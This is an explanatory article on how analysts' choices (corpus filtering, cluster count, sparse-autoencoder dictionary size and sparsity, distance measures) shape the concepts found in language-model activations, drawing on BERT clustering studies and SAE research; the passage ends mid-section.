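# Researcher degrees of freedom in unsupervised concept discovery from neural activations

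## What is unsupervised concept discovery, and where does the researcher choose?

Unsupervised concept discovery is a family of methods for finding what a neural network has learned. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes internally, and uses an algorithm to find groups or directions in those numbers without labels. After that, someone looks at what the members of a group have in common. For example, one group may contain the names of ice-hockey teams, and another the words that open a sentence.

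In an older approach, the researcher picks a category such as "noun" and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that category from the network's internal numbers. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) objected in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* that probes find only categories somebody has already thought of, and that picking the categories brings human bias into the result. They instead formed the groups first and named them afterwards. This removes the need to pick categories in advance but leaves many other choices, such as how many groups to form and how much their members must have in common, which the data rarely determine.

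### Activations and layers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the network as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer recomputes the vector using information from the other tokens. An activation is the vector that one layer produces for one token. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each activation contains 768 numbers. The word "bank" in a sentence about rivers therefore has 12 activations, one per layer, and they differ from the 12 it has in a sentence about loans.

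Each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, so 200,000 words of text give a cloud of 200,000 points at each layer. Concept discovery rests on the hope that points which lie close together, or share a direction, also share a property that the network uses.

Reading the 768 numbers one at a time works badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that networks do not divide naturally into neurons or other architectural components. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own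 combination of neurons. Researchers therefore look for structure in whole vectors, mostly in one of two ways.

### Clustering and dictionary learning

Clustering puts every activation into exactly one group. In the agglomerative version, each point starts as its own cluster and the algorithm merges clusters two at a time until K remain, where K is a number the analyst sets. Ward's criterion decides which pair to merge next. It picks the pair whose union adds least to the total spread inside clusters, and for clusters A and B that increase is

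$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2,$$

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of points in the clusters, and μ_A and μ_B are their average positions. The merges form a tree, so a cluster of British rock bands may join a cluster of American ones further up.

Dictionary learning drops the assumption that an activation belongs in one place. It treats each activation as a sum of a few ingredients from a long list, so that one word can be a surname, German and the start of a sentence all at once. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from such a list:

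$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix W_enc with m rows and n columns and adds a vector **b**_enc of m numbers. ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero. The result, **f**(**x**), is a vector of m numbers, where f_i(**x**) is how strongly dictionary entry i is present. Each **d**_i is the direction in activation space for entry i, **b**_dec is a fixed offset of n numbers, and **x̂** is the reconstruction of **x**. The number of dictionary entries, m, is usually much larger than n. A latent is a dictionary entry together with its direction and the inputs that activate it.

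Training adjusts the matrices, directions and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises activity in the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The analyst sets λ, the weight of the penalty. A high λ gives a sparser code but loses information, while a low λ reconstructs the activation well but uses many latents that are harder to interpret (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

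Training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every **d**_i to match. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing the length of the directions. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its direction, and it also lists more drastic alternatives. Some SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k strongest latents. Others use a different activation function, or a loss that measures the reconstruction's effect on the language model's output.

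An SAE returns latents without names. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions two ways to interpret a latent: looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or intervening along its direction. Cunningham and colleagues automated the first method. They gave a language model text that activated a latent, had it write a description, and then had it use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. They scored each latent by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Of the first five latents in one dictionary, the one for the letter W scored 0.55, and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description predicted the latent's activity worse than chance.

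### A worked example: the words of BERT

Dalvi and colleagues randomly drew 250,000 sentences, about 5 million tokens, from a 359-million-token corpus of 2018 news. This was still far too many tokens for Ward clustering, whose memory use grows with the square of the number of points and reaches about 400 gigabytes at 200,000 points. They therefore cut the sample to about 210,000 tokens by removing words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as closed-class words such as "the", "of" and "she". The memory limit thus narrowed the concepts they could find, since no cluster of pronouns could form once the pronouns were removed.

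They then ran the sentences through BERT and saved the activation of every remaining word at every layer. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. They clustered each layer separately, using squared Euclidean distance and Ward's criterion, and stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial and error.

To name the clusters, three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen ones from the final layer, along with their source sentences. Their consolidated judgment was that 243 (87.1%) were meaningful. Agreement was decent, with a Fleiss κ of 0.61 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The annotation produced 174 distinct labels, of which 152 were semantic and one was syntactic. But the instructions told annotators to look for a semantic link first and a syntactic one second, so the imbalance may come partly from BERT and partly from the instructions.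 The study includes no second set of instructions that would separate the two effects.

Hand labelling was too laborious to repeat for every layer, so the team compared layers using reference concepts, which are categories that people had defined in advance, such as parts of speech. A cluster matched a reference concept if 90% of its tokens carried the corresponding tag. By this rule, 297 of the 1,000 final-layer clusters matched a part of speech and 229 matched a pattern of capitalisation.

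Largely the same team then automated the whole procedure and called it ConceptX. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applied it to seven models without human annotators. The team kept the news corpus, Ward's criterion, the 1,000 clusters and the 90% rule. The overall share of clusters that matched some reference concept ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in the multilingual XLM-R.

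ConceptX changed the earlier study's word filter. It dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times and kept at most ten occurrences of each remaining word, which left 25,000 distinct words in ten contexts each. The earlier study had dropped words that occurred more than ten times, so the two filters are nearly opposite. ConceptX also averaged its results over layers and counted distinct words in a cluster, where the earlier study had counted tokens.

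Both papers analysed the cased version of BERT, but the earlier one reports that 30% of clusters match a part of speech, and the later one reports 13%. Averaging over layers explains part of the gap, because it includes the lower layers, where Dalvi and colleagues found few such matches. It is unclear how much the word filter and the counting rule contribute. Neither number is wrong, but a reader who saw only one would get a rather different idea of how much grammar shapes BERT's clusters than a reader who saw only the other.

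The settings continued to change in later work. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) describes its clustering procedure as identical to that of the 2022 BERT study. It used 400 or 600 clusters depending on the dataset, dropped words with fewer than five occurrences, and sampled 20 contexts per word.

SAEs have since become the common tool. Shu and colleagues trace their spread from small models to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites SAE suites for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen model families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same two-part training loss, which combines reconstruction and sparsity.

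### Where the choices lie

The newer tool has as many open settings as the older one. The table lists ten decisions an analyst has to make, with examples of what researchers have chosen. Here, "discovered concept" means whatever the method returns, whether a cluster, a direction or a latent, and "granularity" means how finely the method divides the activations.

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Examples |
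|---|---|---|
| Input text | Which corpus, and how much of it | News sentences (Dalvi and colleagues, Sajjad and colleagues); film reviews and other task data (Yu and colleagues) |
| Layer | Which activations to read | The final layer for hand labels, every layer for automatic ones |
| Preprocessing | Which words to keep, how to join word pieces | Only words with 2 to 10 occurrences; only words with at least 10; averaging of pieces |
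| Distance | What counts as close | Squared Euclidean distance; cosine distance, which ignores length |
| Algorithm | How to group or decompose | Ward or another merging rule; an SAE with a penalty or with a fixed number of active latents |
| Granularity | How many clusters or latents, how sparse | 400, 600 or 1,000 clusters; 512 to 131,072 latents (Bricken and colleagues) |
| Seed | Which random starting point | The draw of sentences; the initial weights of an SAE |
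| Labels | Who or what names a discovered concept | Three annotators; automatic taggers; a language model (Cunningham and colleagues) |
| Match threshold | How much overlap counts as a match | 90% of a cluster |
| Summary statistic | Which number goes in the abstract | Share of matched clusters in one layer; the average over layers; a mean interpretability score |

Three options in each row would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, complete analyses of the same network. Many of them would raise no objections if described in a methods section.

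### Researcher degrees of freedom

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. Researchers seldom make all of these decisions beforehand. They try alternatives and report what worked. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found that the cut-offs for a "too fast" response included 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among others. Because any of these is defensible, researchers can drift towards the one that gives a result.

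They simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise and counted how often at least one analysis crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which should happen 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures and their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Also being free to collect extra observations after a failed test, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions raised it to 60.7%. They then ran a real experiment with 20 students and obtained the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

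None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right decision, combined with the wish to find something. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that the problem arises even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Write y for the data, φ for the full set of analytic choices and T for the result. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the result is T(y; φ). A researcher who fishes computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead compute a single result, T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data.

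*An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) gives the example of a researcher who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample, but would have left it alone in a sample where it was not. Every such fork adds a path along which chance could have produced a finding, so the error rate for a single fixed analysis no longer applies, even if the researcher truthfully reports running only one test. Choices made before the analysis count too, as stated in the title of a blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018). In concept discovery, the word filter is one of these choices.

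An analyst might sort a network's activations into 400 clusters, find athletes and politicians mixed together, and try 1,000 clusters because the mixture looks wrong. Footballers now have their own cluster, so she stops and reports that the network distinguishes between professions. If the 400 clusters had looked tidy, she would have stopped there and written about something else. Each step is sensible, but she stopped because the clusters looked meaningful, so the fact that they look meaningful is weaker evidence about the network than it seems.

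The 60.7% does not carry over to this setting, because the two BERT studies report shares of matching clusters, not significance tests. Gelman and Loken also concede that multiple paths matter little when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise, and one could argue that 200,000 activations from a fixed network meet that description. Sajjad and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They repeated their analysis with 600 clusters, and again with words that occur 2 to 10 times, and the broad patterns across layers stayed largely the same. The argument works well against sampling noise, but it helps less with choices that change the answer at any sample size, such as whether to report an average over layers or a figure for the final layer.

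### Why there is no referee

With a supervised classifier, the analyst can test each setting on held-out labelled examples, and better predictions mostly settle which setting to use. Clustering has no held-out labels to predict. Ward's method keeps the spread within clusters small, but that spread shrinks whenever K grows and reaches zero when every point is its own cluster, so it can't be used to determine the right K. For an SAE, the analyst can measure reconstruction error on fresh activations, but that error trades off against sparsity, and the analyst sets the balance through λ. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for an equivalent of test loss, which measures error on unseen data, and wrote that they had yet to find anything satisfactory.

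In practice, people decide whether a cluster counts as a concept, and their standard is lenient. Dalvi and colleagues define a concept as a meaningful group of words, where the link may be lexical, semantic, syntactic or morphological. This definition is so broad that most groups of similar vectors will meet it. When annotators find no meaning in a cluster, Dalvi and colleagues label it "uninterpretable" and add that BERT may have learned a relation that people cannot grasp. That may be true, but then such clusters hardly count as evidence against the method, even though meaningful clusters count as evidence for it.

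The best partial substitute is to intervene on the network. SAE training as described here ignores a latent's effect on the model's output, so that effect can serve as an independent test. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model sentences in which it had to name the person receiving an object, then edited its activations to make it act as if the recipient were someone else. Editing along SAE latents brought the output equally close to the target with fewer changes than editing along principal components, a standard way of decomposing data without sparsity. This is evidence that the latents capture something the model uses, but it does not single out one dictionary. The dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty rebuilt activations less accurately, and even with many edits they could not bring the output as close to the target. Which dictionary comes out ahead therefore depends on whether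 the analyst chooses to prioritize few edits or a close match.

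## How does the number of clusters or dictionary entries change the concepts found?

A small number of clusters or dictionary entries may produce one concept for all names, while a larger number may produce separate concepts for cities, politicians and ice-hockey players. Researchers have tried to choose this number from the data, both for clusters and for SAEs, with limited success.

### How ConceptX arrived at 1,000 clusters

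Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard criteria before they settled on K = 1,000. The elbow method plots the distortion against K. Distortion is the total squared distance of points from the centre of their cluster:

$$W(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in C_k} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Because distortion falls as K grows, the analyst looks for a bend in the curve, beyond which extra clusters bring little improvement. The silhouette score also takes account of how far apart the clusters are. For each point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

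$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

lies between −1 and 1, and the analyst picks the K with the highest average.

For eight points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 20, 21, 22 and 23, the elbow method and the average silhouette both give two clusters. The distortion falls from 810 with one cluster to 10 with two, and then only to 2 with four. The average silhouette is 0.92 for two clusters and 0.47 for four, because with four, every point has another cluster close by.

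On language-model activations, distortion favored many clusters and the silhouette score favored few. Distortion kept falling as the number of clusters grew, with no bend to suggest a stopping point, and adding clusters to reduce it produced many with fewer than five words. The silhouette score was highest at 10 clusters. With about 250,000 tokens, the average cluster would then hold about 25,000, which is far too coarse for a concept like "ice-hockey teams".

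A likely reason is that words group at many scales, such as names, names of people and names of athletes. Each further split lowers the distortion a little, so the distortion curve has no bend. But each split also leaves two similar clusters side by side, which lowers the silhouette score, so it favours the few coarsest divisions.

Sajjad and colleagues tried from 200 to 1,600 clusters in steps of 200 and chose 1,000 as a balance between many small clusters and a few large ones, though they acknowledge that it may not be the best value. One of their worries was that a tiny cluster, such as one containing "good" and "great", matches "adjective" almost automatically, so using more clusters raises the match rate regardless of what the network has learned.

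They also state that their findings are not sensitive to K, based on the 600-cluster run mentioned earlier, where spelling-based concepts again appeared in the lower layers and grammatical ones higher up. This is decent evidence that the patterns across layers don't depend on K. It is little evidence about the absolute match rates, because the comparison is of trends, and the curves show normalised counts, which would hide a general rise or fall. For example, 13% of BERT's clusters match a part of speech, but that figure could be different at K = 600.

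The check is also less demanding than it appears, because the algorithm gets from 1,000 clusters to 600 by making 400 more merges in the same tree. Those merges can involve at most 800 of the original clusters, so at least 200 clusters are identical in both runs and the others are merely joined together. Comparing 200 with 1,600 clusters would have been a harder test.

The granularity of the reference concepts also strongly affects how many clusters match them. When Sajjad and colleagues collapsed their part-of-speech tags into broader classes, for example by turning six verb tags into one, the share of the same cased BERT clusters that matched rose from 13% to 42%. For semantic tags, it rose from 7% to 15%. They conclude that models often learn the coarse categories of language without the fine ones. Some increase was guaranteed, since a cluster that is 90% plural nouns is also at least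 90% nouns, but the threefold increase for part-of-speech tags is large.

### Plateaus and distance thresholds

Other researchers choose K by how well the clusters predict the network's output. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, cluster an image classifier's activations at several layers and describe each image by its path, the sequence of clusters it falls into. They measure how well a separate model can predict the classifier's output from the path alone, and call this faithfulness. They also multiply the cluster counts to get the number of possible paths, which they use as a complexity score. They choose the smallest K at which faithfulness levels off while complexity grows only marginally.

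This rule has an advantage over the elbow and the silhouette because it ties K to the network's behaviour. But deciding where a curve levels off is still partly a matter of judgment, and the authors didn't follow the rule mechanically. In one experiment they trained a network on pictures in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. They set K = 3 at the last layer because a sweep kept showing a third region that fitted neither colour. One path through that third cluster contained 416 cats and 431 dogs with patches of mixed colours. The choice seems right, since two clusters would have left no room for a group of ambiguous cases, but they made it after seeing the results of the sweep.

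An analyst can also set a distance threshold, which then determines the number of clusters. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron in an image classifier and merged them by Ward's criterion until the next merge would exceed a threshold. For one neuron that responded to underwater images, a threshold between about 14 and 17 yielded two concepts, scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral, while a threshold above 17 yielded only one.

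Another neuron responded to apples and to sports, which formed separate clusters up to a threshold of about 28. At a threshold of 15, the setting used for the main results, the neuron also had a third cluster of net-like patterns, which was discarded because it held fewer than five images.

O'Mahony and colleagues openly present the threshold as a control that the user sets to the desired level of detail. Eight participants identified the odd image out with 100% accuracy, which shows that the concepts were coherent at the chosen setting. But a single "underwater" concept combining divers and coral would probably have passed as well, so coherence doesn't show which threshold is right. The range of thresholds over which two concepts stay separate is more informative, because it describes the network without depending on any one threshold. Apples and sports stay separate over a much wider range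 than divers and coral.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces clustering with a learned codebook of K vectors and maps each activation to one of them. K sets the granularity of the concepts, just as the number of clusters does in clustering.

### Dictionary size and feature splitting

An SAE's granularity depends on the dictionary size m and on L0, the average number of latents active on a token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that dictionary size is a setting, distinct from the unknown number of features in the network. In this literature, "feature" usually means a property that the network itself represents.

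Researchers justify their choice of m in different ways. They often express m as an expansion factor, the ratio of dictionary size to the length of the input vector. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies networks that outline structures in medical images, compares factors of 8, 16 and 32 and picks 16 as the best balance between reconstruction, latents in use and interpretability.

*ELROND* (2026) trains SAEs on gradients from image generators and compares six expansion factors from 1 to 32. It chooses 1 because 73% of the latents were in use at that size, compared with 14% at 32. However, the largest dictionary had more latents in use than the smallest (9,228 compared with 1,497), so an analyst who cared more about coverage than efficiency could use the same results to justify choosing the largest.

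As a dictionary grows, a general latent often splits into several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, they found three in its place, for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letter of a word, a property anyone can check. One SAE from a public collection for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, had a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L".

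To count splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the k most useful latents and then let it use one more. They recorded a split if its F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) rose by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. They don't consider splitting much of a problem, since the pieces are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful. It matters more to someone counting concepts, because the same property counts once in one dictionary and twice in another.

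### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. In one of the Gemma dictionaries, a latent that appeared to detect words beginning with S had an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" correctly. A latent for forms of the word "short" activated instead. When Chanin and colleagues switched that latent off, the model's preference for "S" as the first letter dropped sharply. They then removed only the part of the latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, and switching it off no longer had a significant effect. For this word, the specific latent had replaced the general one as the source of first-letter information.

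Absorption lowers the training loss. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation for "short" is their sum. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" latent instead has the combined direction, rescaled to length 1, the dictionary needs only that latent, at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the loss is lower when the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

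*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and at higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. No choice of size or sparsity eliminated it. The rates depend on two cut-offs, one for the size of a latent's effect and one for its alignment with the "starts with S" direction, and the researchers set both by inspecting the data. They think the rates are underestimates because their measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

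A label is less trustworthy when its latent stays off on some inputs that fit the label. The inputs that activate such a latent most strongly can all fit the label, so an analyst can find the missed inputs only by also checking those on which the latent stays off.

### Too few active latents

The sparsity level can also distort the concepts found. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) dispute the common view that L0 is a free choice along a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They trained SAEs with different values of L0 on data generated from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct. At 5, every latent combined features that tended to occur together and subtracted parts of features that tended not to.

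Chanin and Garriga-Alonso forced the correct dictionary to use only 5 latents per input. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary, which had the wrong latents. An analyst who compared the two by reconstruction error would discard the correct one. They also prove that when L0 is set below its true value, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

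For a real language model nobody knows the true L0, so they proposed a symptom to look for. Mixed latents share ingredients, which makes their directions overlap. The average overlap across all pairs of latents is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

and in the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 latents, the overlap jumped once L0 fell below about 200. This was also roughly where small sets of latents did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

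An L0 of 200 may not be correct even for Gemma. In one layer, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and the authors recommend their measure mainly for ruling out bad values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, so a single L0 may be too high for some concepts and too low for others.

The earlier absorption study, which has the same first author, also suggests lower L0 values. First-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B worked best with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warned against treating these ranges as optimal because the results varied by letter. The comparison between the two studies is rough because their SAEs differ in more than L0, but the best sparsity seems to depend on which concepts the analyst tests.

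### Stitching and meta-SAEs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether enlarging the dictionary would lead to a "canonical" set of concepts, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. If larger dictionaries only divided up the latents of smaller ones, an analyst could in principle keep enlarging the dictionary until nothing more split. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

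They checked whether smaller SAEs were complete by "stitching", which means moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. Testing every combination would take too long, so they counted a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel relative to the smallest, and adding them cut the reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller SAE had no close equivalent. Between SAEs of equal size, only 6% of latents fell below the threshold, so most of the difference comes from size.

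The proportion of concepts counted as "novel" depends on the threshold researchers choose. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two SAEs from the public Gemma collection, based on exploratory analysis. They chose these values because latents below the threshold tended to improve the reconstruction and latents above it tended to make it worse. A threshold of 0.7 would have given a higher proportion of novel concepts in Gemma.

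"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of one of the larger dictionaries. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

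Combining several features into one latent can also lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary can cover them with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active for a blue square.

These experiments are good evidence that none of the dictionary sizes tested gives a canonical set. The evidence that the latents are compounds is weaker. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions, leaving almost half unexplained, and its size and sparsity were also choices. The four wrong candidates in the GPT-4o-mini test were random latents, so a rough description would often have been enough to identify the right one. All the original SAEs also had an L0 between 35 and 44. If Chanin and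 Garriga-Alonso are right about Gemma, the two Gemma SAEs were far too sparse, and that sparsity may explain some of the apparent effect of dictionary size.

### Is there a correct level?

Some researchers hold that each layer has a correct granularity and that the task is to find it. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) call the appropriate number of concepts in a layer n_ideal. A dictionary with fewer latents than this leaves out concepts or makes single latents cover several, while a larger one contains useless latents or several latents for one concept. This view is appealing because it allows a dictionary to be wrong. Without a target, an analyst can defend any result as another level of description. But Zhang and Wang don't give a way to measure n_ideal from activations, and they acknowledge that evidence for a latent having a single meaning depends on the granularity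 chosen for the concepts.

The opposing view is that concepts form hierarchies with several valid levels, so researchers have to state which level a claim is about. Leask and colleagues come close to this view when they call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes for the task at hand. In their tests, the size that best predicted labels varied by dataset. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) likewise recommends choosing architecture and sparsity together with the level of interpretation. For 13 of its 15 concepts, a ReLU SAE did best when several latents together represented the concept, while an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active often needed only one.

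Splitting alone doesn't decide between these views. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) raises the question of whether splitting is evidence that networks lack hierarchies. The arithmetic of absorption suggests that it need not be, since the sparsity penalty can remove a general latent even when the network represents the general feature.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) provides the best evidence that general and specific features can coexist. It tests SAEs of many sizes on known hierarchies, including word prefixes and cities. As the dictionary grew, recovery of the general feature for words beginning with "a" first got worse, as expected from splitting, and then improved. Across levels of the hierarchies, recovery was generally best with 65,000 or 131,000 latents, where more general and more specific features appeared together. Depending on the sizes chosen,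 an analyst who compared only two could conclude either that larger dictionaries destroy general concepts or that they restore them.

On balance, the hierarchical view fits the evidence better, but it doesn't make every setting acceptable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the activation for "Canada" as a sum of features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Whether to report "country" or "noun" depends on the research question. But an L0 too small to hold all of these features forces the dictionary to blend them, and the blends are wrong at every level of the hierarchy.

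A claim such as "this SAE, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent for most words that begin with S" is easy to check. The broader claim that "Gemma has a concept for words that begin with S" also needs evidence from SAEs with other sizes and sparsity levels.

### Learning several levels at once

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to avoid the choice of a single level. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is one dictionary that contains a series of smaller ones. Its latents have a fixed order, and the first m₁ of them must rebuild the activation without help from the rest. So must the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

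$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here r is the number of nested dictionaries, and the last term, with weight α, helps to bring unused latents back into play.

In ordinary SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, absorption occurred: the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, the small dictionaries at the front of the order are also trained to reconstruct the activation for "Lily", without using the latents that come later. Training therefore favors keeping the general latent active on "Lily", even if a later latent is specific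 to that name.

On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the general latents of Matryoshka SAEs stayed on when a more specific latent was active, while those of a standard SAE switched off. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. As the dictionary grew, their scores on practical tests often held steady or improved, while those of other designs declined.

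*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka training reduces "hard" absorption, where a general latent switches off entirely, but that a "soft" form, which concerns how strongly the latent responds, remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that changing the sparsity level or repeating the training run may not produce the same general latents.

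With nested dictionaries, the analyst also has to choose several sizes instead of one, or a distribution from which training draws them. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that the order of the latents doesn't show which specific latent belongs under which general one. Researchers have to infer those links afterwards, for instance from how often one latent is active when another is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* describes the best way to do this as an open question.

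## How do the distance measure and the algorithm change the concepts found?

Clustering puts activations together when they are close, so the analyst has to decide what "close" means. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, as seen from the origin:

$$d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

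Cosine similarity ignores vector length. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It can rank pairs of vectors differently from Euclidean distance, d, unless the analyst first rescales every vector to length 1. Then d² = 2 − 2cos, so both measures rank pairs in the same order.

### A worked example

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can group the same activations differently. For the activations A = (1, 0, 10), B = (0, 1, 10) and C = (2, 0, 20), A is closer to B by Euclidean distance (1.41, compared with 10.05 for C) but more similar to C by cosine similarity, because C is twice A and the angle between them is therefore zero.

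The third coordinate is much larger than the others and dominates both measures. Without it, A and B are perpendicular, and Euclidean distance also pairs A with C.

Analysts often transform the activations before measuring anything. Centring subtracts the average activation **μ** from each one. This leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but alters the angles, and in the example it reverses the verdict of cosine similarity. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate counts for more just because its numbers are large. Whitening goes further and removes the correlations between coordinates:

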